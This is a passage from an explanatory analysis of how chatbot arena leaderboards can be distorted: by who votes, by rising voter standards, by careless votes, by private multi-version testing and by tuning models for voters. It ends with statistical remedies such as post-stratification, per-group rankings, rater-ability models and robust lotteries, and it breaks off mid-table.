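Arena can't sort votes by profession, but its Expert ranking shows roughly how much difficult prompts affect the results. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compared this ranking with the general one on 1 December 2025, for 139 models and with style control. Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were almost level in the general ranking, at 1460 and 1465. In the Expert ranking, Opus scored 1545 and Grok 1440, so Opus would be expected to win 65% of their battles, compared with 49% under the general ranking.

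Opus gained more than any other model, and Anthropic's models gained 22 points on average. Google's models lost 15 on average, mainly because its small open models did badly on expert prompts. "Thinking" models typically gained 15 points, while the others typically lost 9. That makes sense if the extra thinking helps mostly on difficult problems.

LMArena attributes the differences to experts' higher standards. Arena's help page also says the ranking is based on prompts "created by expert contributors". But Arena selects prompts rather than voters for this category, as it does for its others, so the ranking could include the vote of a student who pasted in an exam problem.

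The Expert ranking helps interpret Scale's result. Claude models gained when Scale selected votes by profession and when Arena selected them by the difficulty of the prompt. They also did unusually well on data processing in Jung and colleagues' analysis. The simplest explanation is that these models are better at demanding technical work and that engineers ask for more of it. To test whether engineers also judge differently, Scale could show engineers' prompts and the resulting answers to people in other jobs.

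### Arenas for specialists

Another approach is to admit only specialists, as MedArena does with clinicians. It verifies American clinicians through their professional identification number or their account on Doximity, a network for doctors, but doesn't verify the credentials of clinicians elsewhere. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 357 clinicians had cast 1,571 votes on 12 models by 1 November 2025. More than 84% of those who gave their credentials were doctors.

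In MedArena's ranking by clinicians, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came first, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. With style control, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking third. The order at the top is uncertain because each model had only about 260 battles, which gives its win rate a margin of error of 6 percentage points, or about 40 Elo points. MedArena also can't show whether clinicians judge differently from patients, because patients didn't see the same answers.

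Clinicians consider more than accuracy when they vote. In the 153 cases where they gave a reason, the most common was that the answer had more depth and detail, at about a third, followed by accuracy and clinical validity, at about a fifth. They may have considered accuracy just as important but had no reason to mention it when both answers were accurate, as will often be the case with good models.

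*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) is more critical of clinicians' votes. The researchers studied MOOVE, a platform on which more than 736 clinicians from at least 28 countries cast 26,804 votes on 13 models. Clinicians could also rate each answer from −2 to +2 on several criteria, with negative ratings for answers that were unsafe, misleading or otherwise unacceptable. The researchers could therefore compare each vote with the same clinician's ratings in 5,168 battles.

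Clinicians rated their preferred answer no higher than the other on harmlessness in 46% of battles, and no higher on accuracy in 39%. Elhassan and colleagues conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety. However, most of these cases were ties in which the clinician considered both answers equally safe and reasonably chose on other grounds. Clinicians preferred an answer they had rated as more harmful in only 4% of battles, and one they had rated as less accurate in 2%.

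Those low figures reflect only the mistakes that clinicians noticed, because someone who misses a mistake when voting will also miss it when rating. Clinicians may therefore vote for wrong answers more often than the figures suggest. The figures can't be compared with the 74% in the maths study, which relied on an independent check.

Elhassan and colleagues make a stronger point about how much a ranking leaves out. The most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, received a failing rating for harmlessness 18% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in second place. Their ranking scores were close enough that the order could be due to chance. A hospital couldn't see the difference in failures from the ranking. The models faced different tasks, so harder cases may explain part of that difference, but the ranking wouldn't show that either.

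Scientists have arenas as well. *SciArena* (2025) describes one where researchers ask questions about recent scientific literature and compare long answers based on published papers. This arena collected more than 20,000 votes in its first eight months. Arena is also working with the company DataTecnica to expand BiomedArena, which evaluates models for biomedical research. Specialists presumably notice more errors in their own field, but there are far fewer of them, so rankings based on their votes will usually be less precise than those from arenas open to everyone.

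### Did voters become harder to please?

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Sometimes the company has changed the model, but an unchanged model could also seem worse because people may expect more of chatbots the longer they use them. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied this possibility in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, using Arena's votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

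To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues looked only at models that did not change. Some were dated versions that companies promise not to alter, such as the GPT-4 of 14 March 2023. Others were open models whose files anyone can download, so a given version stays the same. The researchers excluded names such as "gemini-pro" that can refer to different versions over time. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

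They then measured how often voters pressed the "both are bad" button, using the formula

chance of a "both are bad" vote = the pair's usual level + β × months since May 2023

Each pair of models has its own usual level, because two weak models disappoint people more often than two strong ones. The slope β (beta) therefore measures only how the verdict on the same two models changed. It was 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average level of 17.1%.

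Fourteen pairs of models had at least 50 votes in both May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Voters compared most other pairs over a much shorter time, typically about two months, and 92% of the votes came from 2024. The estimated rise over the whole period therefore combines data from many overlapping pairs. Among pairs that voters judged over at least six months, the share rose more slowly, by 1.10 percentage points a month.

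A typical model on the site from August 2024 would win about 78% of its battles against a typical one from May 2023. Yet across all battles, voters rejected both answers 19.4% of the time at the start and 20.6% at the end. Voters' standards seem to have risen about as fast as the models improved.

### Did the same people become stricter?

The average could rise without anyone changing their mind if easily pleased enthusiasts left and more critical people arrived. Chen and colleagues tested this with the user identifiers in the public data, which are derived from the network address of each vote. They compared each identifier's votes over time and separately looked at how new identifiers first voted.

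| Comparison | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Same pair of models, all voters | 1.71 points | 0.35 |
| Same identifier over at least a month | 1.90 points | 0.25 |
| Same identifier and same pair, more than a month apart | 2.30 points | 1.33 |
| First votes of new identifiers, by month of arrival | 1.25 points | 0.25 |

Returning voters seem to have become stricter, and later newcomers seem to have been stricter from the start than earlier ones. The later newcomers may have expected more because they had used better chatbots elsewhere, or they may have been different kinds of people.

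However, several people can share a network address, so an identifier can appear to become stricter as new people arrive, even though no individual does. This turnover probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because newcomers' first votes became stricter by only 1.25 points a month, compared with 1.90 for returning identifiers. People who keep coming back from a stable address are also unusual. Only 6% of the identifiers appeared over at least a month, though they cast 29% of the votes.

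The study measures experience only indirectly. Within the same month, votes from identifiers with at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad", but people who vote often may have been more critical to begin with. Seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make voters harsher in the next. This is consistent with voters' standards rising gradually, but nobody recorded which other chatbots they had used.

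### Could the questions have become harder?

Voters might also have rejected more answers because they asked harder questions. When Chen and colleagues accounted for each prompt's language, its difficulty and whether it involved code or maths, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. The rise was 1.30 points a month for easy, single-question prompts in English. They also found a rise in each of the seven most common languages.

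These controls can't entirely rule this out, because the data don't contain the prompts. Two questions with the same labels can differ in difficulty, and people may have learned to ask for things that only newer models do well. The best test would compare verdicts on identical prompts. Chen and colleagues could only use prompts that recur frequently on the site, and for those the rise was 1.61 points with a margin of error of 1.9.

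Changes to the website could also explain the rise, since the code for Arena's battle page changed 56 times during the study. Looking only at the periods between changes, Chen and colleagues still found a rise of 1.03 to 2.61 points a month, depending on whether they counted every change or only the major ones. Companies can also run an unchanged model with new instructions, which would probably alter the length of its answers. Pairs of models whose answers stayed the same length still showed a rise of 1.16 points.

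Some of these estimates are well below 1.71, so harder questions or technical changes may explain part of the increase, though it would be hard to explain all of it that way.

### Correcting for rising standards

If the verdicts on all unchanged models drift by a similar amount, those models can serve as a reference for the others. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a chatbot's battles in January and in 25% in June. If the rejection rate for battles between unchanged models rose from 15% to 22% over the same months, 7 points of the chatbot's 10-point increase reflect the general drift, and only the other 3 are evidence that the chatbot has become worse.

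Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift from pairs that didn't include it and subtracted that from its results. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19 points, with three models rising significantly and one falling significantly.

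The correction works whether voters became stricter or their questions became harder, since either would affect all the models. For the same reason, its success doesn't show which happened. It also requires the site to keep old models in its battles, which uses votes that could go to new ones. A company may not want to remove the drift, because if its customers now expect more, the uncorrected figure is a better measure of their satisfaction.

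### Why rankings suffer less

Voters choosing between A and B only have to compare the answers with each other, but those who press "both are bad" are judging them against their own standard. Suppose someone would give Ash's email to a landlord six out of ten and Birch's five. If they accept anything above four, they vote for Ash. If they later come to expect at least seven, they reject both, though they still think Ash's is better.

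Arena's votes follow this pattern. Among 2024 votes with a winner, the stronger model won 66.5% on average, with a monthly trend of 0.00 points (margin of error 0.25). "Both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month over the same period. The stronger model's share fell in the first months of the study, which began in May 2023, but those months had few votes and only a small set of early models.

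The drift can still affect the scores, because Arena counts a "both are bad" vote as a tie. If 64% of votes have a winner and the stronger model gets two-thirds of them, it leads by about 75 rating points. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 percentage points during the first seven and a half months of 2024. If all of those extra votes would otherwise have had a winner, the lead would shrink to about 59 rating points, but the order would stay the same.

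Experienced and new users may also prefer different models even when the average is stable. Experienced users could like one strong model more than newcomers do and another less, and the two differences would cancel out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their pooled figure could hide such differences. The public data include how many times each identifier had voted before, so researchers could fit separate rankings for newcomers and regular voters.

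## How large are the other distortions in arena rankings?

In HUMAINE, raters' ages shifted models' ranks by nearly three places on average, and their politics and ethnicity by one or two. Careless votes and private testing can shift ranks by roughly as much. Developers can gain many more places by tuning a model for arena voters. In April 2025, a customised version of Meta's Llama 4 ranked 30 places above the version Meta released.

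### Careless votes

Arena's visitors get free use of strong models however carelessly they vote, so some probably vote more or less at random. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested how much this could affect the rankings. They treated the ranking from about 55,000 public votes on 64 models as correct, then replaced some of the votes with random ones and checked where three models placed in the recalculated ranking.

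| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama 2 13B | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the models moved five places, one up and one down. Random votes favour no model, so on average they shrink the gaps between scores without changing the order. A lead of 100 points would fall to about 90. The moves in the table must therefore be mostly luck, and they probably reflect small changes in score. The three models averaged fewer than 2,000 battles each. Replacing a random tenth of 2,000 votes typically changes a win rate by half a percentage point, or three to four Elo points, which can move a model several places in a crowded part of the ranking.

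Nobody has measured what share of real votes is careless. Jung and colleagues found that visitors picked a winner in 79% of battles where the prompt was only a greeting. Those picks look arbitrary, but greeting-only battles made up only about 1% of the votes. When Zhao and colleagues made 1% of votes random, only one of their three models moved in the ranking, by two places.

Repeated prompts make the ranking count one narrow skill many times, even if people judge the answers carefully. The 205 versions of the "strawberry" puzzle were only 0.15% of the votes that Jung and colleagues studied, but repetition was far more common before Arena filtered the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 single-question conversations that the arena had sent to models from the AI company Cohere. Removing duplicates cut each month's total by 20% on average.

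Careless votes are hard to filter out because they look like honest disagreement. Zhao and colleagues had four computer science undergraduates compare answers to open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" The students had unlimited time and judged qualities such as reasoning and writing style separately. Even so, their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance.

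Better filtering may not change the ranking much. When Arena began applying its filters more consistently in January 2026, it reported that ranks barely changed, although it warned that scores based on few votes could change more.

### How few votes can change the leader?

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes that would change the top model if deleted. Their program estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, deletes the most influential votes, and refits the scores to confirm that the order has changed.

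Deleting two of 57,477 votes was enough to swap the top two models on Chatbot Arena, both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Deleting three changed which models were in the top five. The two votes were upsets, in which one of the leaders lost to a model ranked below 40th. Upsets matter more in a Bradley-Terry fit because each vote moves a score in proportion to the difference between the actual and predicted results. If a leader is predicted to win 80% of its battles against a weak model, a loss lowers its score four times as much as a win raises it.

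Huang and colleagues ran the same test on other arenas and on professional basketball results.

| Data | Results deleted to change the leader | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

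Close competition can make a ranking fragile even when every result is correct, as in basketball, where the score decides the winner rather than a vote. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking was less fragile because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. MT-Bench also had only six models, so a near-tie at the top was less likely.

This is a worst-case test, and losing two random votes would hardly ever matter. By a rough calculation, the two GPT-4 versions were no more than about a point apart, and models that close are best treated as tied. But when Huang and colleagues ranked by confidence intervals, deleting a small fraction of the votes could also make a model lose its place as sole leader. When models are that close, a few visitors with unusual tastes can decide which one ranks first.

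People can also vote dishonestly to promote a model, and Zhao and colleagues warn that enough such votes would change the ranking.

### A model made for the arena

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, an "experimental" version of its Maverick model ranked second on the arena. Testers soon found that the version available elsewhere behaved differently. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

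In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a different accusation, that the company had trained on test sets. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta later admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit".

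Style control lowered the experimental model only from second to fifth. The length and formatting it measured therefore seem to explain only a small part of the 30-place gap. The gap in quality may have been less dramatic than the gap in rank, because many models in between had similar scores.

### Testing many versions in private

A company can also submit several versions of a model under codenames and release whichever scores best. Singh and colleagues recorded about 5,800 battles on the live site between January and March 2025 and identified anonymous models by asking each one who had made it. This method is approximate, but it attributed 27 versions to Meta, 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories.

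Testing many versions raises the best score even if they are all identical, because one of them will get lucky. The expected gain is

standard error of one score × expected maximum of N standard normal draws

The second factor is 0.56 for two versions, 1.5 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. It grows slowly, and the standard error shrinks as votes accumulate. If each score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest score among 27 identical versions will be about 10 points too high.

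Singh and colleagues tried this on the real arena by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies was noise, because their confidence intervals overlapped. That is correct, since two identical models with intervals that wide would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a company that can choose which score to keep benefits from this noise. The 38-point gap between the two larger models is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time.

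The two sides disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note setting out Arena's case, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions differ. Arena's own simulation used identical versions and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives a similar figure. Arena adds that the gain fades as new votes arrive after release.

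Arena's estimate of the effect of luck is more convincing, but it leaves out the benefit of choosing a version that voters actually prefer. Arena considers that benefit legitimate because a benchmark should help companies find their best model. This is reasonable if arena voters like what other users like. Otherwise, the company will choose the version that suits arena voters. Willison objected that hiding the rejected versions' scores encourages companies to game the ranking and deprives the public of useful information.

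Cohere has a stake in this argument, since its models compete in the arena and some of the researchers had submitted models. Arena denied favouring large companies and said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also said its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that companies could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules were unclear about this.

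Arena's current policy still lets companies test multiple versions of a model in private, with no stated limit beyond the site's capacity. Arena gives the results to the company, which may withdraw a version before testing finishes. If the company releases a model after an anonymous test, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that gives the public early access to a model on Arena must confirm in writing that it will release the same model, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. These rules address the Llama 4 problem and most of the lucky-score problem. They don't include the main reforms Singh and colleagues wanted, which were to publish every version's score and to limit how many versions a company can test, for example to three at a time.

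### Unequal shares of battles

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. On the busiest days, a single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34% of battles, while a model from the start-up Reka appeared in at most 3.3%.

Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not the 8.8% it attributed to the study. The 8.8% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.5%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

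Appearing more often shouldn't directly raise a model's score, because Arena reweights the pairs. But it does make the score more precise and gives the developer more data. Cohere collected 5.9% of the arena's prompts when it had one version on the site and 19.4% when it had three.

Retiring models can distort scores too. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts, even if visitors now ask for things it does better or worse. In a simulation with four imaginary models, retiring one halfway through a change in prompts put all four in the wrong order. The simulation exaggerated the problem, since one model had a 90% chance of beating another on one kind of task and a 20% chance on the other. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

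### What does training on arena data achieve?

More data could help a developer prepare for the arena because prompts are partly predictable. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

To measure the benefit of training on arena battles, the researchers trained three copies of one of Cohere's small models for the same number of steps. The copies differed only in how much of their training material came from arena battles. An AI judge then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts taken from the arena. The researchers also tested each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

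| Share of training material from the arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% equals about 200 Elo points and came with no gain in general knowledge. Arena objects that no human voted in this experiment, so it doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the live site. Singh and colleagues anticipated this objection and pointed out that rankings on ArenaHard closely match the arena's. But that match comes from comparing many different models, and a model trained for these prompts might do better with the AI judge than with visitors.

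MMLU also doesn't measure performance on open-ended tasks, such as writing an email to a landlord. If the trained copies had become better at such tasks outside the arena, some of the gain would be real improvement.

### From arena voters to everyone else

If developers train on arena votes, the voters' tastes may reach people who have never visited the site. Suppose voters favour long answers with bullet points, and a company trains its chatbot to write them. A pensioner who asks that chatbot about a gas bill will also get a long answer with bullet points. Changing the leaderboard would not help, because the chatbot would already have been trained to write that way.

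Arena shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models "to help them improve their models". LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, an older version of the rules, offered them samples of up to 20% of the votes. Arena's *FAQ* says visitors' feedback can "directly influence which models move forward", so votes can shape products even if no company trains models on them.

There is less evidence about how companies use arena data. Meta tuned at least one model, an experimental version of Llama 4, to please voters, but it released a different version, so this is not an example of voters' tastes shaping a model released to the public. Singh and colleagues think companies probably exploit arena data because a high rank is worth so much, but they have no direct evidence.

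The training experiment shows that arena data can change a model's answers a great deal, but it trained the model on material from battles and didn't test training on the votes themselves. The effect on the public is the least certain, because it depends on how far arena voters' tastes differ from other people's, which nobody has measured well. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model, one with arena votes and one without, and having a representative sample of the public compare their answers.

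### How do the sizes compare?

The table sets these distortions beside the effects of style, topic and raters' backgrounds.

| What changed | Size of the effect | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of votes were random | 5 places for two of three models | Simulation with 64 models |
| A company kept the best of 50 identical versions | 11 points, fading after release | Arena's simulation |
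| A company chose between two versions of a model | 38 points, with nine models in between | One real test by Cohere |
| Meta customised Llama 4 Maverick | 30 places | One model |
| 70% of training material came from the arena | About 200 points | AI judge, 500 prompts |
| Only maths prompts counted | 18 places for MiniMax-M1 | The most extreme case among 53 models |
| compar:IA applied style control | 46 places for GPT-5.3 | One of the largest shifts reported |
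| Raters came from one age group | 2.8 places on average | HUMAINE, 28 models |
| Raters came from one political group | 1.5 places on average | HUMAINE, 28 models |

These studies used different models and measures, so the table gives only a rough idea of scale. The HUMAINE figures are averages over all models, while most of the others describe single models, some of which the researchers picked because they moved so far. It is fairer to compare those with the largest difference between groups that HUMAINE's researchers highlighted: Magistral Medium ranked eight places lower among older British raters than among young ones. That is a bigger change than random votes caused in the test by Zhao and colleagues, but much smaller than Meta's gain from customising Llama 4.

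A distortion can also change models' scores without changing their ranks. Voters' rising standards, for example, seem to have narrowed the gaps between models on Arena but not changed their order.

More votes would reduce the effects of careless clicking and lucky scores, but not the effect of customisation. To compare the sizes of these effects properly, researchers would have to start from one set of votes, change one thing at a time and report each result in points. HUMAINE's public votes would allow this for raters' backgrounds and random voting.

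## Can a ranking be corrected for who voted?

An arena's operators can correct its ranking for an unrepresentative mix of raters if they know who the raters are and which population the ranking should represent. Differences of taste are harder to handle, because adjusting the totals won't make people who disagree prefer the same model. Reweighting also won't remove a mistake that most raters share. Some proposed remedies adjust the vote totals, while others give up on naming a single winner.

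### Recruit by quota and reweight

When too few older people answer an opinion poll, pollsters usually give more weight to those who do. This method, called post-stratification, also works on arena votes. As an invented example, suppose the models Ash and Birch meet in 1,000 battles and the site knows each voter's age.

| Age | Votes | Ash's win rate | Share of votes | Share of adults | Weight of each vote |
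|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 34 | 600 | 60% | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| 35 to 54 | 300 | 50% | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| 55 and over | 100 | 40% | 10% | 40% | 4 |

Ash wins 55% of the votes, a lead of about 35 points. To estimate the result for all adults, we can multiply each group's win rate by its share of adults and add the products: 0.3 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.4 × 40% = 49%. Ash now trails by 7 points.

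Reweighting makes the result less certain, because 100 older voters now decide 40% of it. The 95% confidence interval for Ash's win rate widens from 52–58% to 45–53%, and the 1,000 weighted votes are about as informative as 490 from a representative sample. Ash no longer leads, but the votes don't show that Birch is ahead, because the interval includes 50%.

Very small groups make this much worse. If only ten of the 1,000 voters were over 55, each of their votes would count as 40, and one person changing their mind would move the total by 4 points. A site can merge small groups with larger ones, or pull their results towards the average, as HUMAINE's ranking model does. Both methods reduce the noise by assuming the small group resembles everyone else, which may be wrong.

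Quotas avoid the problem by recruiting enough people from each group. HUMAINE did this for 22 groups, but it had to pay its raters. At £9 an hour and about 15 minutes a task, each battle cost roughly £2.25 and the whole study about £54,000. The 82 million votes that Arena had counted by June 2026 would have cost about £185 million at that rate.

Reweighting also assumes that the people who vote resemble the others in their group. Suppose 60% of the older voters in the table use chatbots every week and split evenly between Ash and Birch, while the rest choose Ash 25% of the time, which gives Ash the 40% in the table. If only 20% of all older adults use chatbots every week, Ash's true win rate among older adults is 30%, and its overall rate is 45% instead of 49%. Age weights can't correct this, because they count every older voter equally, so weekly users still make up 60% of the older vote.

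A site could also weight for chatbot use if it had asked voters about it. But every survey leaves something out, and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* lists gender, education and socioeconomic status as attributes that HUMAINE could add. Weighting also requires figures for the whole population. Neither the American nor the British census records which party people support, so the political weights need another source, such as polls or election results.

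Willingness to take part is even harder to correct for by weighting. SEAL Showdown's voters are unpaid volunteers who get free access to models that typically cost hundreds of dollars a month, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). A retired person who joins for that access may have more in common with other keen chatbot users than with most retired people. Researchers could measure the difference by showing the same battles to volunteers and to a random sample of the population.

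### Publish a ranking for each group

A site can show each group's results separately instead of combining them. *Introducing SEAL Showdown* (Gu, 2025) describes early results from Scale AI's arena. ChatGPT led in Europe and tied with Claude for first on the other continents, where Gemini joined the tie in Africa and Oceania. ChatGPT also led among users aged 30 to 50, but tied with Claude among younger users and with both Claude and Gemini among those over 50.

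Gemini may have tied for first place only because there were too few votes to show that it was behind. Under Showdown's rule at the time, a model could share first place unless a rival's confidence interval lay entirely above its own. Smaller groups have wider intervals, and Africa, Oceania and the over-55s were among Showdown's smallest groups. Gemini may instead be more popular with these groups. Gu gives no scores or intervals for them.

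The intervals were probably very wide. In the overall ranking of 20 September 2025, the leader's score had a margin of error of about 8 points. Users in Oceania made up 2.1% of the total. If they cast votes in proportion to their numbers, the margin for Oceania alone would be about 57 points, which is more than the 47 points between first and sixth place in the overall ranking.

Halving a margin of error takes about four times as many votes. The table applies this to two closely matched models and a group that casts 5% of the votes.

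| Margin of error for the group | Votes needed from the group | Votes the site must collect on this pair |
|---|---|---|
| 34 points | 400 | 8,000 |
| 17 points | 1,600 | 32,000 |
| 9 points | 6,400 | 128,000 |

Combining attributes leaves even fewer votes in each group. If age, continent and education were unrelated, about one Showdown user in 740 would be over 55, live in Africa and belong to the site's graduate category. Scale AI reports results only for groups of at least 100 users, so it would need about 74,000 users to publish a ranking for this group.

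The groups can also be broader than their names suggest. Scale AI sorts users by education from their résumés. Its "college" category includes people still studying for a degree, so some of the 88.6% of users it describes as having a college degree hadn't graduated. Its "professional" category includes people with only a bachelor's degree if they work in a professional field. A difference between the two categories could therefore come from age or employment rather than education.

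### Let readers weight the topics

A site that doesn't know its voters' backgrounds can still let users weight the ranking by topic. In a tool built by Jung and colleagues, users can include, exclude or double the weight of topics in a tree. The tool shows the models' win rates in the chosen topics and updates the ranking as the choices change. Users can also open a topic to read its prompts.

Ten people with experience of developing or evaluating AI tried the tool in 45-minute interviews. They included a security consultant, a university lecturer and a credit data analyst. Each used it to choose one of ten models for a particular job, such as tutoring. One participant had considered Claude Opus the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the topics they cared about. Another, evaluating models for maths teaching, kept the school and early university topics and removed the advanced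 ones.

The study shows that people can use the tool thoughtfully, but it didn't test whether they chose better models than they would have with the ordinary ranking. Testing this would require participants to try the chosen models on real work.

Small samples are a problem here too. One participant found that Kimi had won every battle in a maths education topic, but dismissed the result because there were so few battles. With 400 fine-grained topics and 53 models, each model averages only about nine battles with a winner per topic. The tool also uses plain win rates, which don't account for the strength of a model's opponents, so a model could lead a small topic because it was matched against weak ones.

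Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow goals or their organisation's biases. Someone who already favours a model could keep adjusting the topics until it came first. A company could guard against this by agreeing on its weights before looking at the results.

### Score the raters as well as the models

If some raters are careless, a site could try to identify them and give their votes less weight. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, add a number for each rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

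P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(a − b)))

Here a and b are the models' strengths, and r is what Liu and colleagues call the rater's ability. If A is stronger by 1, a rater with an r of 1 chooses A 73% of the time, and one with an r of 2 chooses A 88% of the time. A rater with an r of 0 chooses at random, and one with an r of −1 chooses A 27% of the time.

A computer estimates the models' strengths and the raters' abilities together, but turning the whole ranking upside down and reversing the sign of every rater's ability would fit the votes equally well. Liu and colleagues rule out the reversed solution by requiring the abilities to add up to 1, on the assumption that most raters vote responsibly. When they ran the calculation five times from random starting points without this rule, two runs gave one order and three gave the reverse.

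A test of the method on early Chatbot Arena data required at least 50 votes from each rater, and only 42 raters qualified, out of about 13,000 network addresses. Accounting for the raters' abilities reduced the error in predicting votes by about 2%, from 0.1234 to 0.1208. This reduction is no larger than the reported uncertainty in either figure.

The method did much better at finding bad raters when the researchers created them by altering some raters' votes. They randomised the votes, turned them into ties, reversed the winners, or mixed these changes. The ranking had about 30% as many inconsistencies as rankings from the standard methods, except when votes were turned into ties, which hardly affects the order. The method identified the altered raters with a score of about 90% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

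However, a rater whose votes have been reversed looks just like someone who sincerely prefers the models that most people dislike. Liu and colleagues prove that, of two raters who judged the same battles, the one with the higher ability agrees more closely with the overall ranking. So the method measures agreement with the majority and treats a consistent minority view as error. When r is negative, it counts the rater's votes backwards, so a vote for Birch raises Ash's score.

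Suppose 70% of raters choose Ash over Birch 60% of the time, and the other 30% choose Ash 40% of the time. If every rater casts the same number of votes, Ash wins 54% of them and leads by 28 Elo points. Liu and colleagues suggest warning or excluding raters with negative abilities, meaning those who tend to vote against the overall ranking. If the site excluded the minority here, Ash would win 60% of the votes and lead by 70 points, but the ranking would look more decisive only because the raters who disagreed had been removed.

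If most raters fall for a confident wrong answer, anyone who checks it and votes the other way will seem less reliable. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mainly captures how well raters distinguish between models and how consistent they are with other raters. A fairer test would include some battles in which one answer is known to be wrong and judge raters only on those, so that matters of taste, such as a preference for brisk emails, wouldn't count against them.

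### Rankings for one prompt or one person

Another approach lets the models' scores vary with the prompt. Haghtalab and colleagues describe Prompt-to-Leaderboard, a method by Frick and colleagues that uses Arena's data to produce a separate Bradley-Terry ranking for each prompt. A request for a poem and a request to repair a database could have different top models. This could separate the effect of what people ask from the effect of who they are, but people who send the same prompt would still see the same ranking, whatever their tastes.

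A fully personal ranking would also use each person's background or earlier votes. This would probably add little for most people, since personal information barely improved predictions of participants' choices in PRISM. Most visitors to Arena also cast too few votes to reveal their individual tastes.

### Choose a mix of models instead of a winner

The remedies so far keep the Bradley-Terry formula, or something close to it. Another option is a different voting rule, such as a maximal lottery. It gives each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn using those probabilities wins, on average, at least half of its battles against any rival. If one model beats all the others, it gets 100%. If the leading models beat each other in a circle, several of them share the probability.

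In Khalaf and colleagues' example, English and Spanish speakers disagree only about Models 1 and 3. English speakers prefer Model 1 by 80% to 20%, and Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 by the same margin. If English speakers cast 51% of the votes, Model 1 beats both rivals and gets all the probability. If their share drops two points to 49%, Models 1 and 3 get about 49.5% each and Model 2 gets 1%.

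Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which protects the group that the mix serves worst. The method scores each possible mix by its lowest win rate against any rival in any group, then chooses the mix with the highest score. The table compares three choices in the example, with English speakers casting 40% of the votes. A model matched against itself counts as winning half the time.

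| Choice | Lowest win rate, English speakers | Lowest win rate, Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 only | 50% | 20% |
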